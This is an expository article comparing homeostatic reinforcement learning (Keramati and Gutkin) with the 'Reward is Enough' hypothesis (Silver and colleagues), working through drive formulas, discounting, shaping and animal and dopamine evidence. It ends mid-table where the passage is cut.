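# Homeostatic reinforcement learning and "Reward is Enough": two accounts of what drives intelligence

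## Reinforcement learning, homeostasis and the question of where reward comes from

Reinforcement learning is the study of how an agent, such as an animal or a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward here is a single number that the agent receives at each step. Neuroscientists use the theory to model how brains learn, and engineers use it to build artificial intelligence.

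Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, defined reward as the reduction of a bodily need. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, argued that maximising almost any reward in a rich enough world would produce the abilities people call intelligence. Comparing the two papers raises the question of whether an intelligent agent must have needs of its own.

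### A rat at a fork

Suppose a rat stands at a fork in a maze, with one food pellet one step down the left arm and three pellets four steps down the right arm. The rat is the agent, and the maze and its contents are the environment. At each step the rat observes where it is and takes an action, then receives a new observation and a reward from the environment. Let the reward be 1 for each pellet and 0 for a step without food. The rat's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy, and learning means improving the policy.

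Which arm is better depends on how much the rat cares about delay. Reinforcement learning handles this with a discount factor, written γ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much less a later reward counts than an immediate one. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of its rewards:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³R₄ + …

Here R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. With γ at 0.9, the left arm is worth 1 and the right arm is worth 3 × 0.9³, or about 2.19, so the rat should go right. If γ is 0.5 and the maze and pellets stay the same, the right arm is worth only 0.375, so the rat should go left.

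The rat does not know any of this when it first arrives. For each place in the maze, it has to learn to estimate the discounted sum of rewards it can expect from there onwards. This estimate is the value of the place. A bare stretch of corridor gives no immediate reward but can still have a high value because it leads to reward later.

The rat corrects its forecasts with a prediction error, which is the reward it has just received, plus γ times the value of the place it has reached, minus the value of the place it has left. Say that all values start at 0 and that the rat shifts each value by a tenth of the error. The first time it reaches the three pellets the error is 3, and the value of the last place before the food rises to 0.3. On the next run the rat feels the benefit one step sooner. Stepping into that last place brings no food, but the place now has a value, so the error is 0.9 ×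 0.3, or 0.27, and the place before it gains a little value too. Run after run, value spreads back from the food towards the fork. If the rat keeps taking the right arm, the values settle at 3, 2.7, 2.43 and 2.19, counting back from the food, and by then the pellets cause no error because the rat expects them. (It must also try the left arm now and then, or it will never find out what is there.)

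Neuroscientists took a strong interest in this scheme because dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire in bursts when an animal receives unexpected food. Many of them, including Keramati and Gutkin, think these neurons signal the prediction error.

In "Reward is Enough", Silver and colleagues define the agent as the decision-making system alone and assign everything else, including the body, to the environment. A rat's stomach is therefore part of the environment, and a hunger signal reaches the agent from outside, just as the sight of a wall does.

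The scheme explains how the rat learns to reach the pellets, but not why the pellets are rewarding. The example simply stipulated that a pellet was worth 1. This is not a problem for engineers, who choose the reward themselves. The designers of AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go and chess, gave it a reward of 0 until the end of a game and then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Nobody sets the rewards for a real rat, and the worth of a pellet to it changes with how much it has eaten. Keramati and Gutkin write that the standard theory "does not resolve how the brain constructs the reward itself". They also point out that older theories of conditioning are circular, since animals seek reward and reward is defined as whatever animals seek. Avoiding this requires a definition of reward that an observer can check without watching what the animal chooses.

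### Homeostasis and Hull's theory

One possible source of reward is homeostasis, the process by which living things keep variables such as body temperature and blood sugar within the range they need. The current values of these variables make up the animal's internal state, and the ideal value of each one is its setpoint. In textbook models, homeostasis works much like a thermostat. When a variable drifts from its setpoint, or seems about to, the body triggers a response that pushes it back.

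These models don't explain how an animal works out how to meet its needs. Low blood sugar may trigger the command "go eat", but eating may require the animal to remember a route, avoid a predator and choose between two arms of a maze. Reinforcement learning explains how an animal can learn such strategies, but not what the strategies are for. *A Reinforcement Learning Theory for Homeostatic Regulation* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2011) first proposed joining the two approaches, building on a much older theory of motivation.

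Clark Hull, an American psychologist at Yale, set out that theory in *Principles of Behavior* (1943). He believed that a modest number of equations could describe all behaviour. In *Clark Leonard Hull*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, Beach (1959) judged the book one of the most influential on learning since Pavlov and Thorndike, "if not the most influential". The theory's central idea was drive reduction. A need such as hunger creates a drive, a state of tension that pushes the animal to act, and the animal becomes more likely to repeat whatever it was doing when the drive fell. In today's versions, drive is a number that grows as the internal state moves away from the setpoint.

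Hull kept revising the system, and in November 1949 he restated it as a list of postulates. According to the reinforcement postulate in *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries*, if an animal performs an action in the presence of a stimulus and the nerve signals characteristic of a need diminish at about the same time, the stimulus becomes more likely to evoke that action in future. Another postulate defines the tendency to act as the product of several factors, including drive, habit strength, the size of the food reward and a penalty for delay. Because the factors multiply, an animal with no drive should do nothing, however well it knows the maze. The delay penalty is exponential, like discounting in reinforcement learning.

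Hull measured hunger in hours without food. In his account, drive peaks at about 59 hours and then declines, falling to the threshold for any response at around 100 hours, because starvation weakens the animal as well as motivating it. The modern version of drive, defined purely as distance from a setpoint, does not decline in this way.

Drive reduction was the leading theory of motivation in the 1940s and 1950s. Two everyday facts counted against it.

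Animals act before any deficit exists. Keramati and Gutkin note that animals eat and drink before their internal state has measurably changed, release insulin before a meal begins, and shiver at a cue that predicts cold. Shivering is the clearest problem for Hull. The animal's temperature is already at its setpoint, so shivering moves it away and raises drive. If reinforcement comes only from an immediate fall in drive, the animal should learn to stop. But shivering helps over the next hour because the animal starts warming itself before the cold arrives, and Hull's rule doesn't count that later benefit.

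Animals also work for things that reduce no bodily need. People work for money, and a hungry rat will work for a light that has come before food in the past. Keramati and Gutkin write that drive reduction could not explain how such things come to motivate anyone. This is slightly unfair to Hull, who proposed that a neutral signal acquires the power to reinforce if it regularly accompanies a reinforcing event. But his rule is purely verbal and gives no way to calculate how much power the light should acquire, or how that power should fade when the food comes later or less often. The prediction error from the maze makes this calculation possible by passing value back, step by step, from the food to whatever reliably comes before it.

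So the money problem looks fixable, and the shivering problem might be too, if reward is counted over a longer period. Other experiments pose a more serious problem because they cast doubt on whether a fall in drive is rewarding at all. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) gives most weight to experiments from the 1960s in which researchers placed electrodes in rats' brains, mostly in the lateral hypothalamus. The rats worked eagerly to switch the current on, but when the researchers switched it on, the same current made the rats start eating, drinking or mating. On Hull's account, a current that makes an animal hungrier should be a punishment.

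Feeding experiments support the same conclusion. When rats could press a bar to send food straight into the stomach, some never learned to press, and in studies where rats did learn, they earned only about 30% of their normal calories. Hungry rats ran to a place where they could drink milk but walked slowly to one where it would be delivered into the stomach. Dogs that received a full day's calories through a vein kept eating their usual meals and became obese. A cue that has accompanied eating in a hungry rat can later make the rat eat when it is full, which is hard to explain with a theory that multiplies habit by drive.

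Berridge concludes that hunger works mainly by making food more attractive, and less by making animals want to escape an unpleasant state. He has a stake in this conclusion, having spent decades developing a rival theory along these lines, and the question is still disputed. In one recent study, mice avoided a flavour they had tasted while researchers stimulated their hunger neurons, which suggests that hunger is unpleasant, as Hull supposed. In another, however, mice worked to turn on the same kind of neuron. Still, anyone who wants to revive drive reduction faces the hard task of explaining why, in the feeding experiments, the same calories were so much more rewarding when taken by mouth.

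Beach wrote that Hull's system would not last unchanged, and that Hull had known this. The 2014 paper is one attempt to revise it.

### Two claims and three questions

Keramati and Gutkin are computational neuroscientists, and their claim is about animals. They define the reward of an outcome as how much it reduces drive, and use that reward to train an ordinary reinforcement learning system. They prove that, as long as the animal discounts the future, the policy that collects the most reward is also the one that keeps the internal state closest to its setpoint over time. This is homeostatic reinforcement learning, which some papers abbreviate to HRRL.

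Silver and his three colleagues were artificial intelligence researchers at DeepMind when they wrote "Reward is Enough". Their reward-is-enough hypothesis is that intelligence, including abilities such as perception, language and social skill, can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. They separately conjecture that a powerful enough agent learning by trial and error in a complex environment would in practice develop general intelligence.

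The two claims do not contradict each other. The main example in "Reward is Enough" (2021) is a squirrel that tries to minimise its hunger, a reward that Keramati and Gutkin could have chosen. The claims seem to conflict only if one confuses three questions that have separate answers.

- **Where does reward come from?** Keramati and Gutkin answer this for animals, and only for rewards that correspond to a regulated bodily variable. Silver and colleagues leave it open. In their scheme a reward signal in the environment delivers the number, and it may track hunger, the cleanliness of a kitchen or the result of a game.
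- **Is maximising reward sufficient for intelligence?** This is the subject of the 2021 paper. The 2014 paper does not touch it. The agents in its simulations face small choices, such as whether to peck a green key, a yellow key or neither.
- **Must the reward come from the agent's own needs?** Neither paper argues that it must. Keramati and Gutkin say that extending their theory to social rewards and to the pull of novelty "remains a key challenge", and they do not claim to explain all animal behaviour. Silver and colleagues lean towards no, since they expect intelligence to emerge under many different reward signals.

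The two papers are compatible. Evolution may have built animal reward out of bodily needs, and maximising reward may be enough for intelligence wherever the reward comes from. The papers would conflict only if someone showed that reward has to come from bodily needs. In that case, an agent rewarded for collecting round pebbles, another example in *Reward is enough*, could never become intelligent, however rich its world.

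The meaning of "needs of its own" also depends on where reinforcement learning draws the boundary between agent and environment. If the body belongs to the environment, even a rat's hunger lies outside the rat as decision-maker. The phrase must then mean that the reward depends on an internal state of the agent's body that the agent has to keep within bounds to go on functioning, not that the agent produces the reward for itself. A robot with a battery could meet this condition, but a program learned to play Go extremely well without meeting it.

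## How homeostatic reinforcement learning turns need into reward

### Drive and reward

To put a number on need, Keramati and Gutkin treat the internal state as a point in a space with one dimension for each regulated variable. The setpoint is another point in the same space, and drive measures how far apart the two are:

D(H) = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

Here H is the internal state, h₁ is the current value of the first variable and h₁* is its setpoint. The exponents n and m are free parameters that control the shape of the drive. If an outcome K, such as a mouthful of food, moves the internal state from H to H + K, its reward is the drive before minus the drive after:

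r = D(H) − D(H + K)

An outcome that raises drive has a negative reward, which makes it a punishment.

Take n = 4 and m = 2. If hunger is the only need, drive is then the square of the deficit. Suppose the animal eats food worth 5 units:

| Deficit before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 25 | 75 |
| 6 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 2 | 4 | 9 | −5 |

The same food is more than twice as rewarding at a deficit of 10 as at a deficit of 6. At a deficit of 2, it is punishing because it carries the animal 3 units past the setpoint.

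The curve also makes the animal cautious. At a deficit of 10, a guaranteed 5 units gives a reward of 75, while a coin toss between 10 units and nothing gives 100 or 0, an average of 50. In one of Keramati and Gutkin's simulations, the agent learned to prefer the more predictable of two compartments that supplied the same amount of food on average.

Because of the m-th root, the reward for meeting one need is smaller when the animal has another need. Suppose a meal removes a hunger deficit of 3. If the animal is not thirsty, drive falls from 9 to 0, so the reward is 9. If it also has a thirst deficit of 4, drive falls from about 18.4 to 16, so the reward is only about 2.4. Keramati and Gutkin connect this to evidence that needs compete. For example, hunger suppresses sexual behaviour, and animals short of calcium lose some of their appetite for phosphorus.

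The whole pattern requires n > m > 1. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin, 2025), a review of the theory, gives the condition as m > n > 1 because its formula swaps the two letters. If m were larger than n in the formula above, with n = 2 and m = 4, drive would be the square root of the deficit. Eating 5 units of food would then earn a reward of about 0.9 at a deficit of 10 but 1.4 at a deficit of 6, so a hungrier animal would value food less. The 2014 paper mistakenly gives m = n = 1 as the case in which drive is ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Drive in that case is the sum of the deviations, and the review correctly gives m = n = 2 for Euclidean distance.

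### Why collecting reward keeps the body stable

The paper's main result takes only a few lines of algebra. Let an animal start with drive D₀ and pass through drives D₁, D₂ and so on until it reaches the setpoint, where drive is 0. Its discounted reward is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + …

Every drive after the first appears twice. D₁ is subtracted in full and then added back at a discount, which leaves −(1 − γ)D₁. In the same way D₂ leaves −γ(1 − γ)D₂. Collecting the terms gives

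discounted reward = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The last bracket is the discounted sum of drive. Since D₀ is fixed and 1 − γ is positive, the path with the most reward is also the path with the smallest such sum.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the animal starts with a deficit of 10. On one path, it eats 5 units and then 5 more, so its drive falls from 100 to 25 to 0. The rewards are 75 and 25, and their discounted sum is 75 + 22.5 = 97.5. On another path, the deficit grows to 12 before the animal eats 12 units, so its drive rises from 100 to 144 and then falls to 0. The rewards are −44 and 144, and their discounted sum is −44 + 129.6 = 85.6. The formula gives the same totals, 100 − 2.5 and 100 − 14.4.

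Without discounting, both paths earn exactly 100. An agent with γ = 1 has no reason to avoid getting hungry along the way, as long as it ends up fed. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that an animal must discount future rewards to keep its body stable, and they offer this as a reason why animals discount at all.

The proof covers only paths that stop at the setpoint, whereas a real animal gets hungry again. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)*, Laurencon, Bhargava and colleagues (2024) criticise the original theory for treating homeostasis as an episode with an end, and they restate it in continuous time for a body whose state drifts even while the agent rests. The equation still holds after this change, even on an endless path, as long as drive stays bounded, because discounting shrinks any remainder towards zero.

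### The same policy from a simpler reward

The reward for a single step can be split into two parts. Writing D for the drive before the step and D′ for the drive after it,

D − D′ = −(1 − γ)D′ + (D − γD′)

The first part is a small penalty at every step for being in need. The second is known in reinforcement learning as a shaping term. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding γΦ(after) − Φ(before) to the reward, for any function Φ of the state, doesn't change which policy is best, because the additions cancel along any path except for a constant fixed by the starting point. Here Φ is −D. Yoshida and colleagues note this link to shaping.

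So an agent rewarded for reducing its hunger and an agent only penalized for being hungry have the same best policy. The shaping term can still make that policy easier to learn, because it rewards the agent immediately for reducing its hunger. In the example, the first meal's reward of 75 is a shaping term of 77.5 minus a penalty of 2.5.

An agent cannot gain reward overall by making itself hungry to enjoy eating. If it starts at the setpoint, lets drive climb to 100 and then eats its way back in one step, its total discounted reward is −100 + 90 = −10. The case for discounting also looks weaker, because the need for it comes from rewarding changes in drive and not from homeostasis itself. An agent penalized by its full drive at each step would prefer the first path above even with γ = 1, since its total penalty would be 25 instead of 144.

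### Two fits to animal behaviour

Keramati and Gutkin tested their answer to Hull's shivering problem on a similar case, a 1980 rat experiment by Mansfield and Cunningham. Each day the rats received a distinctive cue and then an injection of ethanol, which cools the body. On the first day their temperature fell clearly below normal over the next two hours, but this drop gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the rats' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

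At the cue, the simulated agent chose between starting a warming response and doing nothing. The ethanol cooled it an hour later either way. The reward for each choice was the discounted sum of drive reductions over the following 24 hours. Warming up early causes a small temperature deviation at first but prevents a larger one later, so the agent learned to do it, and it overheated when no ethanol followed the cue. Keramati and Gutkin set the parameters using the first eight days and left them unchanged for the rest. They gave the agent a ready-made warming response, so it only had to learn when to use it.

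In their second case, Keramati and Gutkin address the finding that food sent straight to the stomach is a poor reward. They add the assumption that the brain calculates reward from an estimate of how food or drink will affect the body, based on its taste and feel in the mouth, while the internal state changes according to what reaches the body. On this view, saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads the brain to expect calories that never arrive. With this assumption, the proof holds only if the estimates are right on average.

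Keramati and Gutkin applied their model to McFarland's 1969 experiment on thirsty pigeons. The birds first learned to peck a green key to get water by mouth. The green key then stopped working, and a new yellow key delivered water by mouth to one group and through a tube into the stomach to the other. Birds in the first group switched to the yellow key, pecked it more and more, and then slowed down as they filled up. Birds in the second group never adopted it. The simulated agents behaved the same way, but this was nearly guaranteed because Keramati and Gutkin had set the estimated value of water that bypassed the mouth to zero.

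A second part of the experiment was a better test. McFarland varied how much of the water came by each route, and the birds stopped after the same total amount whatever the mixture. The model also reproduced this result, using the parameters from the first part. An agent that received half its water by tube pecked more slowly because each peck seemed to bring less, but it stopped at the same setpoint.

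### Avoiding states that would kill

An animal cannot learn that a body temperature of 45°C is bad by trying it. Keramati and Gutkin simulated an agent that started 30 units from its setpoint with no prior knowledge and moved its internal state up or down one unit at a time. At first it moved at random. A long run of steps in the same direction was unlikely (about one in a thousand for ten steps), so the agent usually turned back early, and being punished for an outward step made it less likely to repeat that step. In a million trials it never went more than 40 units from the setpoint.

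Among 100,000 such agents, each run for 1,500 trials, the largest deviation was 61. The simulation had no lethal limit, so we can't tell whether that deviation is safe. The result also relies on the internal state changing in small steps, whereas an animal that can eat a fatal dose in one mouthful gets no gradual warning.

### Evidence from dopamine

If dopamine bursts carry the prediction error, and reward is a fall in drive, then the same cue or drink should cause a larger burst in an animal that needs it more. Several experiments since 2014 support this. In 2020 Hsu and colleagues found that thirst, but not hunger, enlarged the dopamine response to a sound that predicted water. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger* (2025), Mamaligas, Berke and colleagues taught mice that one tone meant food and another meant water. In hungry mice the average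 response to the food tone was about 1.6 times the response to the water tone, and in thirsty mice the water tone had an even larger advantage. Most individual neurons responded to both tones. When the researchers artificially switched on hunger neurons in well-fed mice, only the response to the food tone grew.

One result from the same study fits less well. When the food or water arrived, the neurons of thirsty mice responded about equally to both, although the mice needed water.

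*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (Duriez, Bergerot and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's prediction errors with dopamine recordings. Rats deprived of sodium will drink strong salt solutions that they normally avoid. They also drink lithium chloride, which tastes like sodium chloride but does not correct the deficit, and they largely refuse potassium chloride. The researchers tuned simulated rats to match these choices, then compared the simulated prediction errors with the recordings. In both, sodium and lithium caused a strong response, potassium did not, and the response to sodium weakened as the deficit shrank.

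This is encouraging, but the tests were easy to pass. Duriez and colleagues had built the shared taste of sodium and lithium into the model, and they rescaled the simulated and recorded signals to match at one point before comparing them. Some of the recordings came from only five rats. In simulated rats with enough sodium, more salt produced a negative error, but in real rats dopamine stayed at its baseline.

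In the most informative experiment on the assumption about taste, Grove, Gray and colleagues (2022, *Dopamine subsystems that track internal states*) recorded from dopamine neurons while thirsty mice drank. As expected, many neurons fired as the mice licked, but a second wave began about ten minutes after drinking started, when water was reaching the blood. Water sent directly into the stomach also produced the delayed wave. The researchers then gave mice two flavoured solutions. Each lick of one triggered an infusion of water into the stomach, and each lick of the other an infusion of salt solution. The mice came to prefer the flavour paired with water, unless the researchers silenced their dopamine neurons after the drinking had stopped.

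So the brain registers a drink's actual effect on the body and uses it to revise the value of the taste. The 2014 theory allows estimates of this effect to be learned, and Duriez and colleagues include a rule for updating them, but the original simulations have no dopamine signal when the body recovers. Grove and colleagues also note that attempts to get animals to work for fluid delivered only to the stomach have failed. The brain seems to need a taste to associate with the delayed signal.

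None of this shows that reward is specifically a fall in drive. Older models multiply a fixed value for food by the current level of deprivation, and they too predict stronger responses in needier animals. Keramati and Gutkin listed five predictions, some of which would separate their theory from its rivals:

- Animals that get more of their water by mouth, and less by tube, should reach satiety faster.
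- For a slightly deprived animal, larger portions should become more rewarding up to a point, then less so, and finally punishing.
- Offered one outcome that reduces drive and one that raises it by as much, an animal should take the good one first.
- Animals should learn to take deliberate action against a coming disturbance, such as pressing a lever for warmth at a cue that predicts cold.
- If each lever press suddenly delivers a smaller portion, there should be a brief burst of pressing before the rate settles.

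Yoshida and colleagues, reviewing the theory eleven years later, report no test of any of these predictions. The second has some indirect support from early studies cited by Uchida, Hikida and Yamashita (2022) in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, in which salt was rewarding to animals short of sodium and punishing to animals that were not. But those studies predate the prediction, and they varied the animal's need, not the portion size.

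### The reviewers' objections

The journal eLife rejected the paper, then invited a new version after an appeal. It later published the reviews with replies from Keramati and Gutkin.

One reviewer objected that the proof assumes much of what it claims to show. If reward is defined as a move towards the setpoint, collecting reward will naturally keep an animal near the setpoint. The authors responded by adding the words "Within this framework" to the abstract. The objection is right about the proof's limits. The proof shows what would follow if brains calculated reward this way, but only experiments can show whether they do.

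A reviewer also thought it more plausible that animals discount the future because it is uncertain, and wrote that the paper's explanation solved "a problem that only arises in the proposed formalism". Keramati and Gutkin withdrew the suggestion that theirs was the only explanation, but maintained that their equivalence needs discounting. The shaping result supports the reviewer, because simply penalising the level of drive at each moment removes the problem.

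Another complaint was that the fits came from "fine tuning of unconstrained parameters". The authors replied that they had fitted one part of each experiment and predicted the rest, and that the general patterns held over a wide range of parameter values. They used different values for the rats and the pigeons, so no single set has had to fit both.

Another reviewer thought the account of anticipation merely reinvented incentive salience, Berridge's rival theory. In the mathematical version of that theory, the animal multiplies a cue's learned value by its own present need. Keramati and Gutkin answered that a rat hearing the ethanol cue still has a normal temperature, so its present need is zero, the product is zero, and the rat would have no reason to warm up.

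The editors raised the obvious objection that people overeat and take drugs. In reply, the authors added a bonus, T, to the reward for very tasty food, whether or not the agent needs it. When drive is the square of the deficit, this has the same effect as raising the setpoint by T/2K, where K is the food's nutritional content. With a bonus of 20 and portions of 5 units, the agent behaves as if its setpoint were 2 units higher, so it overeats. But the authors added the bonus to produce this result, and it breaks the link that the proof established, because the agent now collects the most reward by staying above its true setpoint. For drugs, they suggested a setpoint that moves with experience, and a later version of the theory models cocaine addiction in a similar way.

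In the published paper, Keramati and Gutkin propose that drive is surprise, the quantity that organisms act to minimise according to Karl Friston's free energy principle. One of the paper's reviewers wrote as the author of that principle. Surprise here means the negative logarithm of the probability of finding an organism in a given state. If that probability is proportional to e^(−D), where D is drive, a state with a drive of 4 is about twenty times less likely than one with a drive of 1, and keeping drive low means staying in the states typical of one's species. Friston's theory needs no separate reward signal, whereas in Keramati and Gutkin's an animal can learn to regulate itself only by calculating one. Almost any drive function can be converted into probabilities in this way, so equating drive with surprise is easy, but testing the idea is harder. Doubling drive everywhere would leave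 the best policy unchanged but imply quite different probabilities, so behaviour alone cannot confirm it.

### Rewards without a regulated variable

The definition of reward requires a variable that the body regulates, and company and novelty have no obvious one. Yoshida and colleagues point to recent evidence that circuits in the hypothalamus track an animal's social state much as they track hunger, so social contact might have a setpoint too. That would extend the theory, but only if researchers can measure the setpoint independently of the behavior it is meant to explain. Otherwise they could invent a need for anything an animal seeks, and the definition of reward would be circular again.

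Reproduction is a deeper difficulty for the theory. Keramati and Gutkin concede that a stable body may be only a means to having offspring, and that animals sometimes give up that stability, as when parents sacrifice themselves for their young. A parent that goes hungry to feed its offspring moves away from its own setpoint, and under the drive function that is only a punishment.

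## What "Reward is Enough" argues, and whether the source of reward matters to it

### From one reward to many abilities

"Reward is Enough", by Silver and colleagues, proposes that a single objective, maximising reward, can account for vision, language and social intelligence. Researchers in artificial intelligence have usually given each ability its own objective. They trained vision systems to label objects and language systems to parse sentences, and they treated social intelligence as a search for equilibrium in a game.

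"Reward is Enough" argues that the natural world is so complicated that an agent can't do well in it without abilities such as perception, memory and planning. Behaviour that collects as much reward as possible in such a world must therefore include those abilities, even if nobody rewards any of them directly.

To keep its hunger low, a squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, decide where to bury them, remember the places months later and mislead rivals about where the nuts are. A squirrel with a poor memory goes hungry in winter, so a reward for eating already gives it a reason to remember. The same argument applies to an arbitrary reward, such as +1 for each round pebble an agent collects. To collect as many as possible, the agent may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry rock and eventually run a pebble company.

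"Reward is Enough" claims that the abilities arise as by-products of maximising any one of many different rewards. The claim would be trivial if the designer could choose a different reward for each ability, for example by rewarding grammatical sentences to get grammatical sentences. The paper also distinguishes its claim from the older reward hypothesis, which says that maximising a cumulative reward can express every goal. Its own claim is about what an agent must be able to do to pursue even one goal.

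The best evidence in "Reward is Enough" is AlphaZero. Earlier researchers had divided Go into openings, shape, tactics and endgames, and had struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them from wins and losses alone, and it discovered new openings. In chess, the same algorithm learned different skills, such as keeping its king safe. The step from Go to general intelligence is still an extrapolation, because a Go board is far simpler than a natural environment such as a forest, and AlphaZero never needed language or had to deceive anyone.

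### The hypothesis and the conjecture

The argument so far is about what the best behaviour must contain, not how an agent comes to behave that way, so the hypothesis could be true even if evolution had fixed the squirrel's every move. Silver and colleagues accept that some knowledge has to be innate, because a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had a chance to learn that lions are dangerous.

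"Reward is Enough" conjectures that a powerful agent would acquire the abilities associated with intelligence by trial and error. A rich world contains more possible situations than any designer could prepare for or any brain could store, so an agent has to keep learning how to act in the ones it meets. Silver and colleagues do not guarantee how much experience this will take, and they acknowledge that one can construct environments in which learning fails.

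That caveat matters when the reward gives an agent no hint of how to reach it. Suppose the pebbles lie behind a door with a ten-digit code. The best policy opens the door at the first attempt, but an agent that guesses at random needs ten billion attempts on average. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can also learn by predicting what it will observe next, building a model of the world and watching other agents. In AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), an interview with the psychologist Stephen Hanson, Sutton said, "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution."

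### Hunger as part of the environment

Silver and colleagues count the body as part of the environment, so a reward calculated from hunger is external in their sense. Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Sutton, had described this boundary in more detail in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012). He divides the environment into an external part, outside the animal, and an internal part, inside the animal but outside its reward-based learning system. The internal part contains a "critic", which turns events into reward signals.

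On this view, every reward signal an animal receives comes from inside its own body. For example, the signal that makes a nut worth finding comes from circuits in a squirrel's brain that respond to both the nut and the squirrel's hunger. Praise likewise triggers a reward signal in the brain of the person who receives it.

Homeostatic reinforcement learning therefore fits the 2021 scheme without changes, and the drive formula is one possible critic. Barto writes that the framework "does not care" where the reward signal comes from, and includes drive reduction among the theories it can accommodate.

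The agent does need some way to tell how hungry it is. If it cannot sense its deficit, the value of a meal seems to change for no reason. It might still infer its hunger from its recent meals, since "Reward is Enough" lets an agent base its actions on its whole history.

An agent whose reward has nothing to do with its body may still look after its body. Suppose a robot collects one pebble per step and has 20 steps of charge left. It can carry on until it stops for good, or it can spend ten steps fitting a permanent power supply and then collect one pebble per step indefinitely. The totals depend on the discount factor:

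| Discount factor | Carry on | Fit the power supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 18.2 | 90.4 |
| 0.9 | 8.8 | 3.5 |

The robot keeps its battery charged when γ is 0.99, although it gets no reward for doing so, but lets the battery run down when γ is 0.9. So a need can arise as a means to some other goal, but only if the agent looks far enough ahead and knows that a flat battery will end its reward. It can't learn this by running flat, because it would not be able to start again. A drive based on charge would penalize the robot at every step as the battery drained, while it still had time to act. "Reward is Enough" suggests battery life as a single goal that might lead to general intelligence.

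### Rewards that serve another goal

Evolution favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal could hardly learn to feed itself if births were its only reward. Barto summarises computer experiments on what animals should find rewarding instead, which he ran in 2009 and 2010 with Satinder Singh and other colleagues. Singh later co-wrote "Reward is Enough".

The researchers separated fitness, which scored an agent's success, from the reward the agent learned from. A program searched through many possible reward functions and measured the fitness of simulated agents that learned from each one in a range of environments. Agents could achieve higher fitness when their reward also covered activities less directly tied to survival, such as exploration. What an agent learns by exploring can help it later, even if exploring brings no food at the time.

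Barto concludes that hunger and curiosity differ only in degree. Eating contributes to reproduction more directly and reliably than exploring does. Animals can evolve rewards for things that stay useful over many generations, and learn about things that change, such as where this year's nuts are.

This helps explain cases that are difficult for homeostatic theory, such as a parent going hungry to feed its young, since evolution could make feeding them rewarding in itself. Curiosity doesn't seem to derive from bodily needs either. Barto cites studies in which monkeys worked on mechanical puzzles for hours without being given any reward and hungry rats sometimes explored instead of eating. Children explore so soon after birth that they have had little chance to associate exploring with food.

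Silver and colleagues adopt the same idea in a footnote, saying that an agent's internal reward may differ from the design goal it serves. They suggest that learning from such a reward may explain how a baby's brain develops into an adult's. The experiments don't affect their hypothesis, which concerns the best behaviour for a given reward. But they are relevant to the conjecture, because a learner with limited time may succeed with one internal reward and fail with another, even when both serve the same goal.

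### How much the choice of reward matters

Silver and colleagues expect many different reward signals to lead to intelligence, so they think the choice between them matters little. They point out that a squirrel would need much the same abilities whether its goal was to minimise hunger, minimise pain or live as long as possible.

This robustness must have limits, because an agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step, whatever it does, has no reason to learn anything. Hunger requires far more of an agent, but unlike the pebble reward it can be satisfied. Harry Klopf, whose ideas strongly influenced Barto, argued in the 1970s and 1980s that homeostasis was a poor organising principle for artificial intelligence, because organisms try to maximise things instead of keeping them level. Barto illustrates the difference by comparing a search for a particular website, which can stop once the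 site is found, with a search for the best-tasting wine, which in principle requires trying every wine.

Sutton similarly said in the AIhub interview that homeostasis and reward maximising have something in common but are also "like opposites". In his account, a homeostatic system is told what to do and tries to reduce an error to zero, whereas a reward maximiser has to work out what to do. His description of homeostatic systems fits a thermostat, but Keramati and Gutkin's agent has to discover for itself how to reduce its drive.

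Homeostatic reward differs from a reward for collecting pebbles mainly in having a ceiling. By the equation in the previous section, an agent's total discounted reward cannot exceed its initial drive. Once the agent can reliably feed itself, more ingenuity earns it nothing, whereas a pebble collector can always gain from a better method. A squirrel in a cage with a full bowl needs hardly any intelligence to satisfy its hunger, but a pebble collector in the same cage would still have a reason to work out how to escape. The squirrel would need much more intelligence to feed itself in a forest with hard winters and animals that steal its food. Whether a bodily need can drive intelligence therefore depends on how hard that need is to meet in the agent's environment.

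Silver and colleagues are more critical of minimising surprise, the principle to which Keramati and Gutkin linked drive. They argue that it can't produce an intelligence that people could direct towards a wide range of goals, and that it might not produce abilities needed to win a mate or a game of chess.

Whether the objection holds depends on what the agent expects. If it expects only the bodily states typical of its species, minimising surprise will never make it play chess. But a designer could build an agent that expects to win at chess, and it would then minimise surprise by winning. The designer would have chosen the agent's goal, as engineers do when they choose a reward. A designer could also give an agent a setpoint of a million pebbles. The mathematics of drive can therefore represent goals that have nothing to do with a body, though Keramati and Gutkin use it only for animals'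 physiological needs.

### One number for many needs

Critics of "Reward is Enough" object that a scalar reward, which is a single number, can't represent all of an animal's aims, such as eating, drinking, avoiding injury and finding a mate. They favour a vector reward, which has a separate number for each aim.

Part of their case is mathematical. Designers often turn several objectives into one by taking a weighted sum, which can make some good compromises impossible to choose. Suppose an animal can spend the day in one of three places, each of which leaves it with different deficits:

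| Place | Hunger | Thirst | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Drive (n = 4, m = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
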